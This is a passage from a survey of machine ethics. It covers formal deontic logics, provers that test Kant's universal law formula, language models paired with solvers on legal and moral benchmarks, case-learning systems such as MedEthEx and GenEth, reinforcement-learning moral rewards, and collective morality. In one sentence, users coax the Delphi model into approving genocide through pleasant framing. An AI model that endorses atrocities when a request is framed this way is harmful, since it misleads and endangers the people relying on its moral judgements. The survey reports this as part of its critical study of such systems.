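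Benzmüller and colleagues found a contrary-to-duty problem in European data protection law. A company ought to process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them. To these rules they added a customer agreement that obliges the company to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, Nitpick could find no situation that fitted these statements, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The prover also proved that it is obligatory to kill Mary, who plays no other part in the case. In system E, Nitpick found a situation that fitted all the statements and another in which there was no duty to kill Mary.

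LogiKEy can also test a philosopher's argument. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that all action requires, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant every other agent the same right. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized this argument in an extended form of Carmo and Jones's logic, and Isabelle verified that the conclusion follows. The automated provers also helped them find and fix some minor gaps. But people who reject Gewirth's conclusion mostly doubt that needing something gives anyone a right to it. The formal proof uses an axiom about goodness to get from "my freedom is a necessary good" to "I ought to pursue it", and a critic can reject that axiom.

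### Kant's test

Gewirth hoped to derive duties from the mere idea of an agent, and Kant had hoped for something similar. Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on maxims that they could also will as a universal law. A maxim is an agent's principle of the form "I will do this act for this purpose". It passes the test if the agent can, without contradiction, will a world in which everyone acts on it, whether or not the agent would like that world.

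Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Suppose someone who needs money falsely promises to repay a loan. On the logical interpretation, the maxim fails because if everyone did this, promising would die out and nobody could make a false promise. This reading has trouble ruling out killing, which remains possible however many people do it. On the practical interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. False promises would stop bringing in money because lenders would not believe them, and someone who kills to get ahead could not count on living to enjoy the result.

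Thomas Powers argued in 2006 that Kant's ethics suits machines because it relies on formal rules. According to Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Powers also saw two obstacles: a machine must sometimes withdraw a conclusion when it learns more, and nobody had defined Kant's principle precisely enough. In 2018 Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means. They said they only wanted to show that their reading of Kant could be useful in machine ethics, not that it was correct.

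Singh tried to represent Kant's principle accurately. In this version, a maxim consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal, and it is prohibited if it would no longer be effective when everyone willed it. Singh added this principle to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle with about 100 lines of code. A liar needs someone to believe the lie, so the program can prove that lying is wrong from the premise that if everyone lies about something, nobody will believe it. It permits jokes because their purpose is to amuse, which doesn't depend on belief. Singh also found that the principle becomes inconsistent if it applies to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", so the program has to exclude them.

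Singh wrote eight tests to measure how faithful a system is to Kant. They require, for example, that obligations never conflict and that the system can prohibit killing. Singh's new system passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic passed none. Singh checked the new system against the tests while building it, which makes its result less impressive.

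One of the harder cases is the murderer who comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that you may lie to him, because he is hiding his plans and assumes you don't know them, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to people like him. Singh's program also permits the lie, but for a different reason. According to a comment in the code, the assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof didn't use them.

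### Olson's logic of universal law

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also adopts the practical interpretation, but represents causes explicitly. Singh's definition only requires the goal to be true exactly when the agent wills the maxim. In Olson's logic, the act has to cause the purpose. A maxim has the form For(act, purpose), with no separate place for circumstances. The main rules are these:

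- If doing an act causes a result, then whenever the agent does the act, the result occurs.
- Nobody wills something and its opposite.
- If one thing implies another, anyone who wills the first wills the second.
- Willing anything requires certain facts, such as being alive.
- Acting on a maxim means that the agent does the act, wills the purpose, and acts in a way that causes the purpose.

Replacing the names in a maxim with "every" or "some" turns it into a universal law. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "every", while anyone or anything named only in the act becomes "some". In Olson's example, Karli wants money to travel, so she falsely promises Jan that she will repay it. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

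The test then adds two assumptions to a description of the world: that Karli wills the universal law, and that she wills her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, acting on the maxim is impermissible. Otherwise it is permissible. For the false promise, Olson supplies three background facts:

- **Others have the same purpose.** Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- **Promises need belief.** A promise to repay gets you travel money only if the other person believes it.
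- **Belief needs honesty.** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
2. Someone else wills to have travel money, so Karli wills a world where somebody makes a false promise.
3. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, so she wills that too.
4. She therefore wills that promises to repay do not get anyone travel money.
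5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so she wills that her false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
6. Nobody wills something and its opposite, so she does not will that her false promise gets her the money.
7. But she also wills her maxim, which implies that her false promise does get her the money. So she does will this.
8. Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

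The proof is valid, but the third background fact is much too strong. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, a single false promise ends all trust. Karli's maxim already includes one, her own, so it contradicts itself even before anyone turns it into a universal law. If the description of the world also includes a false promise that somebody once made, even an honest promise to repay can't get Karli any money, and under the logic she is forbidden to borrow honestly.

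Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, a point Powers had made, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". This should help, because if people stopped believing promises only when most were false, Karli's lie would work in the actual world and fail in the universalised one, as Kant's argument requires.

Olson gives two more cases. In the first, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Under the universal law, everyone would murder their rivals, and Karli would be murdered too because at least one other person wants the job. In the second, she never helps anyone, to have leisure. If everyone did the same, nobody would help her, and since no rational agent can live without some help, she would be willing her own death. But she must be alive to will anything. Kantians call the conflict in this second case a contradiction in the will.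 It supports a duty to help some people at some times, whereas the contradictions about murder and false promises support strict prohibitions.

From the second case Olson derives an obligation to help someone. But in this logic an obligation applies to an act together with its purpose, and the purpose in the proof is still leisure. So strictly speaking, Olson has proved that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*, which is not what Kant had in mind.

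### Tennis on Sunday morning

The practical interpretation condemns an act if it works only because other people don't do it. That fairly describes cheating, but it also describes a lot of harmless behaviour. Suppose Karli plays tennis at ten on Sundays because the courts are empty while her neighbours are in church. If everyone who wanted an empty court came at ten, the courts would be full. Her maxim fails for the same reason as the false promise, although she isn't wronging anyone.

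In Olson's logic, the verdict depends on a detail of notation. If the programmer writes the act as `play(court, sunday_at_ten)`, the time is a separate item and becomes "some time" in the universal law. Everyone who wants an empty court then plays at some time, and the players can spread out over the week, so no contradiction follows. If the programmer writes `play_sunday_at_ten(court)`, the time is part of the act, everyone arrives at ten, and Karli is not permitted to play. The definition gives no reason to prefer either notation.

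A Kantian would probably reply that Karli's real maxim is to play when the courts are free, which everyone can do. Singh mentions a similar reply in a more serious case. Critics say that a man's maxim of marrying a man fails the test because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians answer that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves. These replies seem right, but whoever corrects the maxim has to know which features of the situation matter morally, which the test was supposed to help determine. The corrected tennis maxim also contains a circumstance, "when the courts are free", and Olson left circumstances out.

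### How narrow may a maxim be?

Olson had a good reason for leaving circumstances out of maxims, because people who can include any circumstances they like can make almost anything pass the universal law test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Very few people are called John Doe, so lenders would still trust everyone else. Singh concedes that the program can't rule this maxim out without a definition of morally relevant circumstances.

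Olson's method blocks the use of names by replacing them with variables, but it doesn't block narrow purposes. Suppose Karli lies to get money for a trip to a beekeeping museum in Slovenia. Even if everyone with that purpose made false promises, most promises would still be honest. Under the original third fact, her maxim would still fail, because one lie destroys all trust. The obvious repair to the false-promise proof replaces "nobody" with "most", but then people would still believe her and her maxim would pass, so the tailoring problem returns.

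Descriptions can also leave out too much. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of Karli murdering Jan, and that a maxim using this description might be permissible. Olson calls this a "sincere limitation" and accepts that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. That weakens the case for the approach, which was meant to spare programmers from building in their moral intuitions.

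### Willing whatever follows

Karli is inconsistent only because of the rule that anyone who wills something wills everything it implies. Otherwise, she could will that everyone makes false promises without willing that promises stop working. But the rule seems to remove the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee, and the doctrine of double effect depends on that distinction. Under the rule, a bystander who wills to throw the switch, knowing that this will kill the workman, also wills his death, just as someone who wills to have a tooth out also wills the pain.

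Olson defends the rule by arguing that nobody can be committed to a goal and know what it implies without being committed to those implications too. This is plausible if "wills" means something like "accepts as part of the plan", but not if it means "intends". Olson could still distinguish intending from accepting by using the maxim itself, since For(act, purpose) names only the purpose and the rule about implications applies only to Wills. But Wills would then not represent intention, so it should not be used to decide whether someone meant to cause a harm.

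As Olson states it, the rule also covers implications that hold only given the background facts. In ordinary logic, every statement implies every true statement. So if the background facts include an earthquake, everyone who wills anything wills the earthquake. And if they include Karli's lack of travel money, she can't consistently act on any maxim to get some, even by working for it, because she would will both having the money and not having it. Adding times to the logic would solve the money problem, since lacking money on Monday is compatible with having it on Friday. Solving the earthquake problem would require a narrower rule, perhaps one limited to what the agent's own acts bring about.

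### Where the axioms and facts come from

Many people who build machines to reason from moral axioms write in a list, such as "do not harm" and "help others", and then have to add exceptions for cases such as surgery. Olson objects that such a machine can't question its own axioms. Olson also rejects learning the axioms from what people think, because that infers what ought to be from what people believe. Olson instead uses a single moral axiom, the Formula of Universal Law, and adds only non-moral facts.

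This reduces the number of moral axioms, but the conclusions then depend largely on background facts. Singh's program can't classify lying as wrong without a premise about trust, and Olson's false-promise proof depends on an implausible premise. The proof also assumes that someone else has the same purpose as Karli. Olson justifies this by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her purpose, but that shows only that somebody might.

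*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an agent meant to work without any human moral assumptions. The agent tries to minimise expected free energy for all agents and the environment together. Expected free energy is roughly how far the agent expects its predictions to miss what happens. In the paper's example, the agent divides scarce water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. But the designers still decide how much weight survival and ecological balance get, and they add a norm that no community may go more than a day without water. Predictability is also a poor substitute for goodness, since harmful events such as famines can be predictable.

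### How hard the computations are

Powers thought that formal rules are generally easy to compute with, but this is true of only some logics. For system E, a procedure can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. No such procedure exists for the higher-order logic behind LogiKEy, or for the logic of "everyone" and "someone" that Olson's maxims require. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that this often causes no trouble in practice, because many problems fall into parts of the logic that are easier to handle. Their examples support this, but they also report that when a student tried a logic of agency that requires infinitely many possible situations, the search tool stopped responding because it only looks for finite sets of situations.

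In Olson's system, it is harder to show that a maxim is permissible than that it is impermissible. A program can declare a maxim impermissible as soon as it finds a contradiction. To declare it permissible, the program would have to establish that no contradiction exists, which in general no amount of searching can do. By default, Olson treats any maxim the logic can't prove permissible as impermissible. A machine that applied this default whenever its search ran out of time would rule out many innocent actions.

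Even when a procedure exists, it may take too long. A household robot deciding which of 40 tasks to do has about a trillion possible combinations. If its duties interact, it may have to check a large share of those combinations unless it finds a shortcut. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines how much computation moral reasoning requires, for human minds as well as machines. Neither can use a theory to decide what to do if they have to act before the calculation ends.

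### Language models that write the logic

Singh and Olson both assume that someone has already translated the situation into logic. Large language models can now attempt this translation and leave the reasoning to a solver. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined language models with LogiKEy. They used 103 cases, 47 of them typical of bioethics. Each case has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect the two. The model translates all three into formulas, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

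The researchers tested two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, with four logics. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, producing a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. Standard deontic logic cannot handle Chisholm's example, but it still did better than the two conditional logics, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. One likely reason is that the models made more syntax errors in the conditional logics. Ordinary first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, did worst overall but best on common-sense reasoning.

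An explanation in this experiment can be valid without being good. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to give it. When the first proof in standard deontic logic failed, GPT-4o added the premise that you ought to give the treatment when its life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason not to treat no longer applies. This premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. Isabelle can check whether the conclusion follows from such a premise, but not whether the premise is true.

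*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written rules, where answers can be checked against a correct one. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a solver then runs. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's o3 on the hardest cases. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others show macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to each of the two possible answers.

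| | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Claims about tax law | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Housing law | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |

Using a solver greatly improved results on baggage fees and housing law, but made o3 worse at judging claims about tax law. The 44.4% score for tax owed was the best of any model, though with only 35 hard cases the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Dou and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, to write better Prolog. Its score on baggage fees rose from about 16% to 60% when it had examples to follow, but its score on tax owed stayed below 10%.

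When the strongest models failed at housing law, they had applied the wrong rule more than nine times out of ten. In the tax calculations, they more often had the right rule but the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. A solver can't correct either mistake, because it only deduces what follows from the program it receives. Olson's test likewise can't correct a misdescribed maxim.

Letting a model search the text can help it find the right rule. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *DAR*, by putting the statute in a file that the model could search and reread, instead of including all of it in the prompt. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, though newer models have since replaced both. The weaker open models got worse with the same tools. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and on baggage fees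 every open model dropped to nearly zero. Some of these models used about four times as much text per case as the stronger models and still got the wrong answer.

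## Moral principles learned from cases and rewards

Logic programs and Kantian provers apply moral principles that a person has written. Bottom-up systems learn from judged cases or from rewards instead, and some produce a written principle that people can check.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, started with Jeremy, a program that doesn't learn and shares its name with the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, the user rates how much pleasure it would bring, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely this is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. For example, an action that is very likely to please one person somewhat, and not very likely to hurt another badly, scores 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The action with the highest total counts as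 right. Jeremy could therefore allow a surgeon to kill a healthy man for his organs, and Anderson and colleagues gave up on single-principle theories for reasons like this.

### Ross's duties and the patient who refuses

Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. The list is plausible, but when two duties conflict, Ross only advises people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues worried that people could then justify whatever they liked by calling the convenient duty the most important one. They wanted a program to infer the ranking of the duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

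The program MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty.

In one case, a patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic, but refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs.

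| | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

Accepting scores the full +2 on autonomy because the patient understands his situation and nobody is pressuring him. The project's ethicist judged that the health worker should accept.

MedEthEx learned from this case and three others in which the patient's decision was not fully autonomous. One patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms because he believes false rumours about it, and the health worker should accept his refusal. Another, who has convinced himself he is free of cancer, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The third is depressed and refuses simple surgery that would transform his life. In the last two cases, the health worker should try again.

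The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. MedEthEx got its negative examples by swapping the right and wrong options in each case. According to the rule it learned, one option is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy.
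- It leads by at least 1 on avoiding harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 3 on doing good and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, so accepting meets the first condition and trying again meets none of the four. Under this principle, the health worker should try again only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and the refusal would lead either to some preventable harm or to the loss of a large benefit.

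### What the rule adds to the examples

This kind of dilemma has 18 possible cases. In nine of them the decision is fully autonomous, and the rule is always to accept it. The table shows the other nine, with the three training cases marked.

| | No preventable harm | Some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No benefit lost** | accept | try again | try again |
| **Some benefit lost** | accept (training) | try again (training) | try again |
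| **Large benefit lost** | try again (training) | try again | try again |

The rule therefore covers 14 cases that were not in the training set. Twelve of them are easy, because if trying again is right when some harm is at stake, it is also right when severe harm is at stake and nothing else has changed. But the four examples don't settle the other two, which are the cases in the top row with harm and no lost benefit. A rule that required some lost benefit as well as harm would have fitted the examples equally well. MedEthEx left out that requirement because its algorithm tends to place conditions on as few duties as possible.

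Anderson and colleagues take the learned rule to support Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. Under the rule, some harm alone is enough reason to try again, but some lost benefit alone is not. However, harm alone is one of the two cases that the four examples left open, so the program couldn't have discovered the verdict on it from them. The rule's verdict does match the project's own answer for that case, so the ethicists may well agree with Ross.

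The examples show that fixed weights would not work. Suppose harm, benefit and autonomy had positive weights h, b and a. In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 on harm and 2 on benefit and trails by 2 on autonomy, so 2h + 2b must be greater than 2a, and h + b greater than a. In the antibiotic case, 3a must be greater than 4h + 4b. But 4h + 4b is greater than 4a, so 3a would have to be greater than 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. Full autonomy works more like a veto than a weight, and a logical rule can express that.

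Much of the moral judgement goes into assigning the scores before the program starts. Someone has to decide that a refusal on religious grounds is fully autonomous and that a refusal because of a rumour is not. Judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous is probably harder than the question MedEthEx is used to answer.

### EthEl, GenEth and a clinical adviser

The same approach later guided EthEl, a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. Franz Inc., whose software the project used, describes the robot in *EthEl* as the first programmed to act on an ethical principle.

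GenEth extends the method to other dilemmas. The program starts with no list of duties and builds one as an ethicist enters cases (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must either name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. This check is useful even to people who don't build robots, because it shows where a set of judgements is inconsistent or incomplete.

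In one domain, GenEth learned a rule from six cases for when a car should take control from its driver. The rule prefers one option to another if it meets any of five conditions, such as doing better at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car could take over and swerve into an empty lane. Leaving the driver in control meets the first of these conditions and taking over meets the second, so the rule ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases are too few and expect more cases to refine the rule, but a rule that is consistent on its training cases can still contradict itself on a new one.

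Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains as a test of GenEth, and they agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the test partly measured whether other ethicists shared the verdicts used to train the program. On every question, a majority agreed with GenEth. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment.

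Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, think true-or-false rules are too blunt for most hospital cases. Their advisory program, METHAD, uses a network of weighted connections to turn 20 facts about a patient into a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). Training sets the weights, but people choose what each point in the network stands for, such as autonomy. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* rejects the list of duties and argues that a machine may eventually have just one, to bring about enough expected welfare. Defenders of this view say that the Andersons beg the question when they assume that a single principle needs exceptions.

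### Guarini's network and the case against principles

Particularists doubt there are any moral principles to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the view to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. Its best-known modern defender, Jonathan Dancy, thinks moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs rules to find them. A feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. When critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, Dancy suggested that neural networks might provide a model.

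The philosopher Marcello Guarini built neural networks that learned to classify moral cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the first, which was trained on 22 cases such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" and then classified 38 more fairly well. It could become biased towards men or women unless Jack and Jill did the same things in the training cases, and it couldn't give reasons for its verdicts.

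Guarini trained a later network on 59 cases of killing or allowing to die, with various motives and consequences, and tested it on 267 more. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time and outputs a number, where 1 means permissible and −1 means impermissible. The values of 24 units inside the network represent each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, so Guarini could measure which cases the network represented as similar.

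The most interesting cases come from another of Thomson's thought experiments, in which you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die if you unplug yourself. Thomson compared this to pregnancy after rape. Guarini trained the network to treat escaping an imposed burden as permissible if it meant letting someone die, but not if it meant killing them. The network forbade the killings, but one of them lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones in the network's internal space.

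Guarini explains this by supposing that killing pushes a case towards "impermissible" and escaping a burden pushes it towards "permissible", with the balance changing at the last step. Two checks support this explanation. The network outputs "impermissible" when given only "Jill kills Jack", and "permissible" when given the escape from a burden with a meaningless input in place of the verb. It therefore seems to use contributory standards, which determine whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much. Such standards are a kind of principle, though weaker than a rule that killing is always wrong.

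Guarini also argues that someone who learned nothing general about features could not classify a new case. Dancy can answer that features count for or against an act by default, but that other features may reverse this. Guarini replies with the example of a large man stuck in the only exit from a cave full of people. Killing him to save everyone is morally more like badly wounding him than like asking him to push harder. This similarity is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act even when saving the others justifies it.

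The experiment undermines Dancy's appeal to neural networks more than it undermines particularism. Guarini chose the verdicts, and if killing always counted against an act in those verdicts, a network trained on them would probably learn that pattern. A particularist could train another network on cases where pleasure counts in favour of giving a present but against a sadist's cruelty.

### Moral theories as rewards

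Guarini's network only evaluates actions, whereas a reinforcement learning program tries them out and comes to favour those that earn it more reward. A designer can therefore try to make the program behave well by rewarding good behaviour. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called ethics shaping, which learns extra rewards and penalties from records of human behaviour. The method assumes that most of that behaviour is ethical, so a car trained this way might speed wherever most drivers do.

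Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi instead derived rewards from moral theories in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Pairs of simple learners repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Selfish learners received their own payoffs, and moral learners received one of several other rewards:

- A utilitarian learner receives the sum of both players' payoffs.
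- A deontological learner pays a penalty if it defects against a partner who has just cooperated.
- A learner with the virtue of equality receives more the closer the two payoffs are.
- A learner with the virtue of kindness receives a fixed reward whenever it cooperates.

These rewards change which choice is best. In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, cooperating always adds 3 to the total payoff, so a utilitarian should cooperate whatever its partner does, which lets a selfish partner exploit it indefinitely. An agent rewarded for equality has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the payoffs are equal in both. The deontological penalty doesn't apply when both players keep defecting, so it gives them no incentive to start cooperating. In a 2024 study of larger, mixed populations, the same researchers found that some kinds of moral learner could steer selfish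 learners towards cooperation.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, they then trained a language model, a small version of Google's Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with utilitarian and deontological rewards. This training could undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier, and some of the new strategies carried over to other simple two-player games. One advantage of these rewards is that anyone can read what the designers asked for. But a game with two moves leaves out most of what makes moral choices difficult, including working out which moral considerations apply.

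Turning a moral theory into a reward can also lose much of the theory. The reward for kindness could just as well be a reward for obeying a duty to cooperate, and nothing in it concerns character. Jakob Stenseke's artificial virtuous agents are closer to virtue ethics. Separate neural networks represent different virtues, and each acts as a disposition that experience adjusts. The designer chooses an overall goal to represent eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, and the agents strengthen the dispositions that serve it. Stenseke tested them in a tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by taking more of a shared resource but all suffer if everyone does so. The agents learned to cope with the resulting cooperation problems. Whether their dispositions are virtues depends heavily on the goal, since agents given a bad goal would learn bad habits in the same way.

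*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposes training such agents in role-playing games. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who must feed a family, can take bribes, and only later learns the consequences of letting certain people in. Vishwanath and colleagues would encourage virtues by adding to the training objective a term that favours certain kinds of behaviour, without changing the game's own rewards. They classify the resulting agents as explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense because the agents can learn to be moral from experience. That classification seems too generous, because a spam filter also learns from experience without reasoning about honesty.

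### Delphi and what replaced it

Others wanted machines to learn from as many people as possible. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that household robots search the web for common opinions about an action, since imitating millions of people might be safer than following a few ethicists. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues applied a similar idea to a language model, Delphi. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, largely from American crowd workers, and people who checked its answers accepted about 92% of them. Delphi could adjust its answers to context, rating it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill a bear to save your child, and wrong to explode a nuclear bomb to save your child.

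Users soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy, which suggests it had learned to respond to pleasant phrases as well as to moral features. It also gave a single verdict on questions that divide people, although pooling many people's judgements is itself a difficult problem.

General-purpose language models have since taken Delphi's place. People ask them moral questions directly, and their developers train them with human ratings and written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of principles, and then trained it on the revisions. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for most of its guidance. This design is a hybrid, because people can read the principles but cannot easily inspect how the network uses them.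 These models can also give reasons for their verdicts, which Delphi was not built to do, but giving good reasons may not show moral understanding.

### Can judgements show what is right?

Olson objects to inferring what ought to be from what people believe, and this objection applies to all the systems that learn from people's verdicts. A machine that learned from the verdicts of a slave-owning society would accept slavery. More data would not help, because it would contain the same mistake.

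The Andersons reply that they learn only from cases on which ethicists agree. They extract a principle from these cases, test it on further ones, and revise it when it gives the wrong answer. This follows John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements about cases are adjusted in light of each other until they fit together. Agreement among people who have thought carefully about a case can be evidence for their verdict, though it doesn't make the verdict true, much as agreement among doctors is evidence for a diagnosis. The evidence is weaker if the experts influenced one another or all had the same training.

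Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect this to be less restrictive than it sounds, because people agree more about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral choice, so a car that hands control back to its driver just before a crash has not avoided the dilemma.

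Reflective equilibrium also needs a principle that people can examine. An ethicist can read MedEthEx's four conditions and object that some preventable harm shouldn't be enough to justify trying again. GenEth can trace each condition in its principles to the case that produced it. With Delphi, critics could only collect bad answers and retrain the model.

The same objection applies to written principles. Singh tested the Kantian program partly by checking that it could prohibit killing, and would presumably have rejected a version that couldn't. Like the Andersons' method, this test relies on a judgement about a case.

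## What collective morality means, and why judgements are hard to pool

Delphi produced a single answer to questions that the people who trained it had answered in many ways. Whether that answer counts as the group's morality depends on what "collective morality" means. The term has at least three meanings: the pooled moral judgements of many people, the norms that arise and persist in a population, or what a group is committed to as a group.

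Suppose a town is about to allow driverless cars and must decide what a car should do when someone is waiting to cross where there is no marked crossing.

- **Pooled judgements.** In a survey, most residents say that the car should stop for children and old people but not for anyone else.
- **Norms.** On the streets, drivers stop for nobody. People on foot wait for a gap, and drivers honk at any car that holds up the traffic.
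- **Commitment.** Years ago a town meeting adopted a road charter, which tells drivers to stop for anyone who is waiting, whatever their age.

An engineer building the town's morality into the cars could therefore write three different programs. The norm can survive even though most residents disagree with it, because a driver who stops when nobody else does may get hit from behind. Evolutionary game theory studies how such norms spread and last. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar gap among language models, whose shared conventions can differ from what each model tends to choose on its own. The charter could bind the residents even if none of them liked it.

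### What a group is committed to

Margaret Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, explains how a group can be bound in this way. If you decide to have lunch at a certain café, you can change your mind, but if you and a friend agree to have lunch there, you can't cancel the agreement alone. Gilbert calls this a joint commitment. It arises when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and everyone knows that they have all done so. From then on, each has the standing to demand that the others keep to it and to rebuke anyone who doesn't.

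A person can have the standing to rebuke someone without being justified in doing so. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (2011), Gilbert imagines Beth and Mary out for a walk together when Mary starts to draw ahead. Beth has the standing to rebuke her, but if Mary is so sensitive that a rebuke would make her seriously ill, Beth would not be justified in giving one.

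People can also be jointly committed to a belief or a value without holding it personally. Suppose Betty and Joe are jointly committed to the view that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, Betty must not act amazed, whatever she privately thinks. Members of a large population can be jointly committed even if most of them have never met, and they can authorise a person or body, such as a town council, to make further commitments for them.

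The commitment need not be a good one. Gilbert's own example is two men who agree to set fire to a dry valley in California. Evolutionary models use the term more narrowly. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) use it to mean an exchange of promises, and they note that their model does not directly apply to Gilbert's idea.

Some groups may also be agents. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. List thinks firms, courts and states qualify, because social scientists can't explain what these groups do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and he thinks we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require. Workers on strike act together, but only the individual workers are agents. The argument is weaker for a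 small town council, because someone who knew how each councillor voted might be able to explain everything it did.

The members of a group agent can disagree a lot, but the group must still draw on their views to form beliefs and goals that are consistent enough to act on.

### Two majorities and a contradiction

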